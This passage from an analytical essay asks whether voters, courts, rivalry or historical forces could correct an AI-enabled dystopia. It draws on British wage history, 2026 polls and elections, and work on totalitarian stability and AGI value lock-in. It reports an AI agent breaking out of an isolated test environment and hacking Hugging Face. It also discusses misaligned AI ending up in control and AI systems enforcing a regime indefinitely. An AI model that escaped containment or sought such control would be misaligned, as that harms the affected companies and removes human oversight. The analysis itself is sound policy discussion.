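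In Allen's model, inventions such as mechanical spinning and the steam engine roughly doubled the yearly return on capital, from about 10% to more than 20%, and capital's share of national income rose from 20% to over 40%. Workers saved almost nothing, so owners' profits paid for the factories, houses and railways that the new industries needed. By the middle of the century, investment had caught up with the technology, and wages then rose at least as fast as output.

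This happened because owners needed workers to use new capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2. At that value, 1% more capital per worker raises wages by about 5% relative to the return on capital, so workers' total pay grows by about 4% relative to owners' income. If AI raised the elasticity to 2, the same investment would raise wages by only 0.5% relative to the return on capital, and workers' total pay would fall by 0.5% relative to owners' income. Investment would therefore reduce workers' share of income further, whereas in Britain it restored that share.

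Allen considers other influences on wages, including cheap American grain and the chance to emigrate, to be secondary. Political reform came too late to have started the recovery, because wages were already growing by almost 0.9% a year between 1830 and 1860, and Parliament first gave large numbers of urban working men the vote in 1867. Laws did more to improve conditions that wages don't measure, such as child labour and the length of the working day.

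| What improved workers' lives | Did it depend on someone needing workers? |
|---|---|
| Investment | Yes. Machines earned nothing without people to run them |
| Strikes and unions | Yes. Employers lost money when people stopped work |
| Emigration | Yes. Countries overseas were short of labour |
| Factory laws and the vote | Partly. Parliament feared unrest, but people who could vote had some power even if nobody needed their work |
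| Cheap imported grain | No |

AI that could do most jobs would remove the first three causes, though it might make many goods cheaper, as grain imports did. Britain's recovery is therefore poor evidence that markets would correct an AI dystopia without help, though it offers more hope to people who already have the vote.

Historians also disagree about the pause itself. Gregory Clark believes workers gained more from the industrial revolution than owners did, but Allen rejects this. Nicholas Crafts accepts that output grew faster than the buying power of wages but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true because the prices of what workers bought rose faster than the prices of what they made. If Crafts is right, the high cost of living held workers back more than machines did, and the industrial revolution is not an example of technology sharply cutting labour's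 share.

### What Americans did about AI in 2026

Few British workers could vote during the pause, but Americans can, and in 2026 many of them wanted AI to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, including one by CBS News. CBS News' own report, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), describes the public as hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

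| Poll in 2026 | Answer | All respondents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | not published |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 54% |
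| Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% |

CBS News and Quinnipiac polled people within ten days of each other, but their results differ by 22 points. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since Quinnipiac's question specified powerful systems and gave a reason for waiting. Even the lowest figure is a majority, so a politician who promised to slow AI down would have many potential supporters. But none of these questions mentioned drawbacks, such as slower economic growth or a Chinese lead. People who want a slowdown may also fear different things, and delay alone would not protect anyone's privacy or income.

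In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). The investment bank Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Analysts still expected spending on AI to remain strong in 2027 (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

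Residents have this power because data centres need land and electricity, which they would still need if AI did every job in the country. But companies can build in another county or country. Elon Musk remarked after the election that data centres in space looked "pretty appealing", though they would cost much more. Blocking a data centre also doesn't settle who owns the AI in the next one or what the owners may do with it.

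On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Franzen (2026) writes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they can now investigate the administration, bargain over spending, pass bills and block the president's nominees. Hashim expects Democrats to pass a law within months that requires tests and government approval for the most powerful models.

President Trump could veto a strong law. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a law after a defeat like that, but adds that nothing about Trump is certain.

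It is unclear how much AI contributed to the result. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim believes AI decided few votes outside some local contests. The poll and Hashim could both be right, because a lifelong Democrat can call AI a major factor without having considered voting for anyone else.

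The election did show that AI companies can spend money on a campaign and still lose. Two groups critical of the industry set out to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. But campaign groups critical of the industry spent $44.4 million, while those favouring it spent $27.9 million. The result is better evidence that rich donors disagree about AI than that ordinary voters can overcome them.

### Lawsuits, promises and competition

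States can also act without Congress. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which an AI agent broke out of a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from risky practices. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

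The suit relies on existing law, so California did not have to wait for the federal government to act. The state may not win, and courts usually step in after the damage is done. This case is also unusually easy to describe, because the hack had a date, a victim and an identifiable source. A graduate whom no company hires, or a population that slowly loses influence over its government, would have much more trouble finding someone to sue.

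OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. The company cited its steps since the hack, including stronger safeguards, published reports and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. A company can take such voluntary steps faster than Congress can pass a law, but it can also abandon them when they become expensive, and they do not bind its competitors.

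Many people inside the industry acknowledge that problem. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research could make AI progress too fast for people to understand or control. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

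The statement called for the ability to slow down, but not for an actual slowdown. It shows that many of the best-informed people want that ability and that even a chief executive doesn't feel able to slow down alone. It doesn't show how much they would give up to get it. The employees could have threatened to stop work, which would have been powerful while their companies still depended on them. If AI takes over AI research, they will lose that option before most other workers do.

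In September Amodei called for a more moderate pace, but Trump refused. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Still, the Cold War rivals did sign treaties, so competition makes an agreement difficult but not impossible. Trump's refusal is also the policy of one president, and the constitution requires him to leave office in January 2029.

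The events of 2026 show that Americans can still punish politicians, block construction and take a powerful company to court. By early December, none of this had slowed AI nationally or given people a share of the income from it. If AI changed society as gradually as steam did, voters would probably have time to try several remedies over the next few elections. But if AI takes over most AI research in 2027, as some forecasters expect, the most important decisions will come before the next presidential election.

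### Why earlier tyrannies ended

Correction can also fail because a regime abolishes elections and independent courts. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks how long such a regime could last. He uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake people's beliefs and behaviour, by terror if necessary. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union became much less murderous after Stalin died in 1953, as did China after Mao died in 1976.

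It would be comforting if such regimes collapsed because they work so badly, but Caplan argues that the opposite is closer to the truth. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He identifies three causes of change:

- **Succession.** Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, but neither made sure that a true believer would follow. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands.
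- **Loss of faith.** Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many stopped believing in their own system.
- **Outside rivals.** Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, which had no serious opposition at home.

If a regime stays open to the world, its future leaders may lose faith in it. If it shuts itself off, as North Korea did, it learns little from other countries and eventually falls so far behind that they could remove it at little risk. Caplan concludes that totalitarianism would be much more stable if it covered the whole world, because its leaders would have no competitors and no better society to envy.

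His evidence is thin, as he admits. There have been few totalitarian regimes, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell together, so those governments count as roughly one case. He also points out that ordinary authoritarian governments, which mainly want to stay in power, have lasted well and hardly face the dilemma. They can often make their citizens reasonably prosperous and let them see other countries. An AI dystopia could take that form, with comfortable officials, citizens under surveillance and no campaign to create a new kind of human. It might then last for generations without any further technology.

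Caplan argued in 2008 that better surveillance would do little to prolong a totalitarian regime. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the main threat to the regime came from secret sceptics near the top. He worried more about brain scans that could expose those sceptics, psychiatric drugs and genetic engineering that could make people docile, and life extension that would let a dictator rule indefinitely. AI might achieve the same ends by other means.

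| What changed past regimes | How AI might prevent it | What this would require |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | An AI system goes on enforcing a ruler's aims after the ruler dies | AI whose aims stay fixed for generations |
| Loss of faith | AI replaces officials who might come to doubt, and looks for doubters among the rest | AI that can run a government and reliably obeys |
| Outside rivals | AI researchers keep a closed country competitive, or help it defeat its rivals | A country that can match or outpace everyone else |

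The last row matters most because it could resolve Caplan's dilemma. Closed countries have stagnated partly because their scientists had little contact with the outside world. A regime with millions of artificial researchers might close its borders without stagnating. No existing system can do what the second column describes.

### How AI could preserve a regime's values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution built from artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. It would have to preserve its values, keep acting on them and survive attempts to stop it. They assume only AGI, which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

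Written rules preserve values poorly because circumstances change. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AI system that had learned a ruler's views in great detail could answer such questions, and the regime could store it unchanged.

Storage can be extremely reliable because computers keep information as discrete digits, which they can copy exactly. Suppose each copy of a digit independently has a 1% chance of being wrong after a year, and the regime then resets every copy to match the majority. The majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 years with three copies, and about once in two billion years with 11. An earthquake could destroy every copy in a building, so the regime would keep copies in many places.

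Acting on the values is harder. People who carry out orders have desires of their own, and so might AI systems, since nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the aims its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think people could probably solve this problem with enough time and effort. If people fail but keep building more powerful systems, misaligned AI will probably end up ruling, and that could be at least as hard to reverse.

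Even an AI that started with the right aims might change as it learned. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision and tell the copy only what it needed to know. It could also brief several copies differently, let them argue, and take a majority vote. As a last resort, it could ban any line of thought that might change its values, including philosophy and new technology.

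To survive, the institution would need military and economic power that nobody could challenge. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered people, and watch everyone closely enough to stop them from making dangerous weapons or organising a rival. Volcanoes and asteroid impacts threaten civilisation mainly by blocking sunlight, so machines with another source of energy could keep running until the dust cleared.

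A regime wouldn't have to achieve all of this at once. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to prepare for several centuries. There might therefore be no single day when people lost their last chance to change course. A society could also use this method to preserve good values, for example by protecting basic rights or ensuring that elections continue.

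Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is possible but don't claim that it is likely. They consider their claims about storage and survival solid, but are less sure that AI systems could keep the same values for so long. Holden Karnofsky considers lock-in one of the weakest points in his "most important century" essays, which argue that AI could determine the very long-term future. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". These doubts matter less for a dystopia than for claims about trillions of years, since a regime that lasted only three centuries would still outlive everyone who remembered anything else.

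### What could still bring it down

Rivalry between states is the most serious obstacle to a bad order becoming permanent. Finnveden and colleagues assume either a dominant institution or an agreement among most of the world's powers, and neither exists. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that one country or bloc might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others. Caplan thought this very unlikely, because modern communications would stop the leading country or bloc from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. Competitors have usually matched the best AI models within months, which supports Caplan's view.

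A lead of a few months could be enough to secure lasting control if AI progress runs away, because the leader's advantage might grow faster than rivals could copy it. The two questions that divide the forecasts, how fast AI will progress and whether a bad order would last, are therefore connected. Slow progress would give a regime time to oppress people but would probably deny it the means to become permanent. If progress ran away, there would be less time for an ordinary dystopia, but whoever gained control might be able to keep it.

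Rivals could also stop competing. In George Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian states fight one another without end, and their citizens have no better society to compare with their own. Caplan thinks such a world could be stable as long as all of its states stagnated. Finnveden and colleagues add that governments could jointly build an AI system to enforce a bargain between them. Democracies could use it to keep the peace, but it could also let dictators guarantee one another's rule.

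Rulers who punish criticism also make terrible mistakes. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and people in such regimes are afraid to deliver bad news. An AI adviser would have no career or family to protect and might report honestly, provided the ruler had not trained it to flatter. But even terrible mistakes don't always end a regime. Mao stayed in power after a famine he caused killed about 30 million people. Hitler's declaration of war on the United States was fatal to his regime because the United States was strong enough to defeat him. If a regime had no rivals, its bad decisions might hurt the population for centuries without ever dislodging the rulers.

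Digital copies have a similar weakness. Comparing them protects against random damage but cannot reveal a flaw that every copy has had from the start. Systems with the same hidden fault could all fail on the same day. Such a failure might free people, or leave them without power and food if machines ran everything.

Technology can also change what people value and who has power. Farming helped create hierarchies, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. A regime that kept inventing things would risk producing something that undermined it, including AI it could not control. A world government could stop research, and Caplan thinks that stagnation might make such a government more stable. This objection, like the one about mistakes, is therefore much stronger while several independent powers compete.

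It is less clear how much ending ageing would prolong dictatorships. Caplan believes that Stalin and Mao might still be in power if medicine had kept them healthy. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because other people remove most dictators before old age does. Ending ageing would thus mainly help the few who had already eliminated every challenger, and they are the ones who could make a dystopia permanent.

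Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one remains. If those were the only two possibilities, his figures would imply about a one in five chance that the world ends up with a single government. These are guesses from before modern AI, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he expected rivalry between countries to protect freedom.

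It also shows a danger in some remedies. Caplan feared that people would create a world government to prevent some other catastrophe, and that this would make a worse one possible. An international agreement to slow AI does not require a world government. Countries can inspect one another's data centres and remain independent, as they did when they inspected one another's missiles. An agency with its own army and exclusive control of the most powerful AI would be much riskier, even if its founders had good intentions.

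### How much permanence matters

How much concern a bad future deserves depends on how long it would last as well as how likely it is. For example, a 30% chance of a dystopia that lasts sixty years, about as long as the pause in British wages, amounts to an average of 18 years of dystopia. A 1% chance of one that lasts ten thousand years amounts to an average of 100 years, more than five times as much.

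How long a dystopia would last also affects how it compares with a singularity. If societies recover from nearly all dystopias within two or three generations, human extinction could deserve more concern than a dystopia three times as likely, because extinction is permanent. That argument is much weaker if many dystopias would be permanent too. Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might even be worse than extinction. In his 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter, he also wrote that if totalitarian regimes are bound to fall quickly, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk at all.

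This way of counting gives people born thousands of years from now the same weight as people alive today. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would see much less difference between the two kinds of dystopia, since sixty years is most of a lifetime. An English weaver who started work in 1800, for example, gained little from the rise in wages after 1840.
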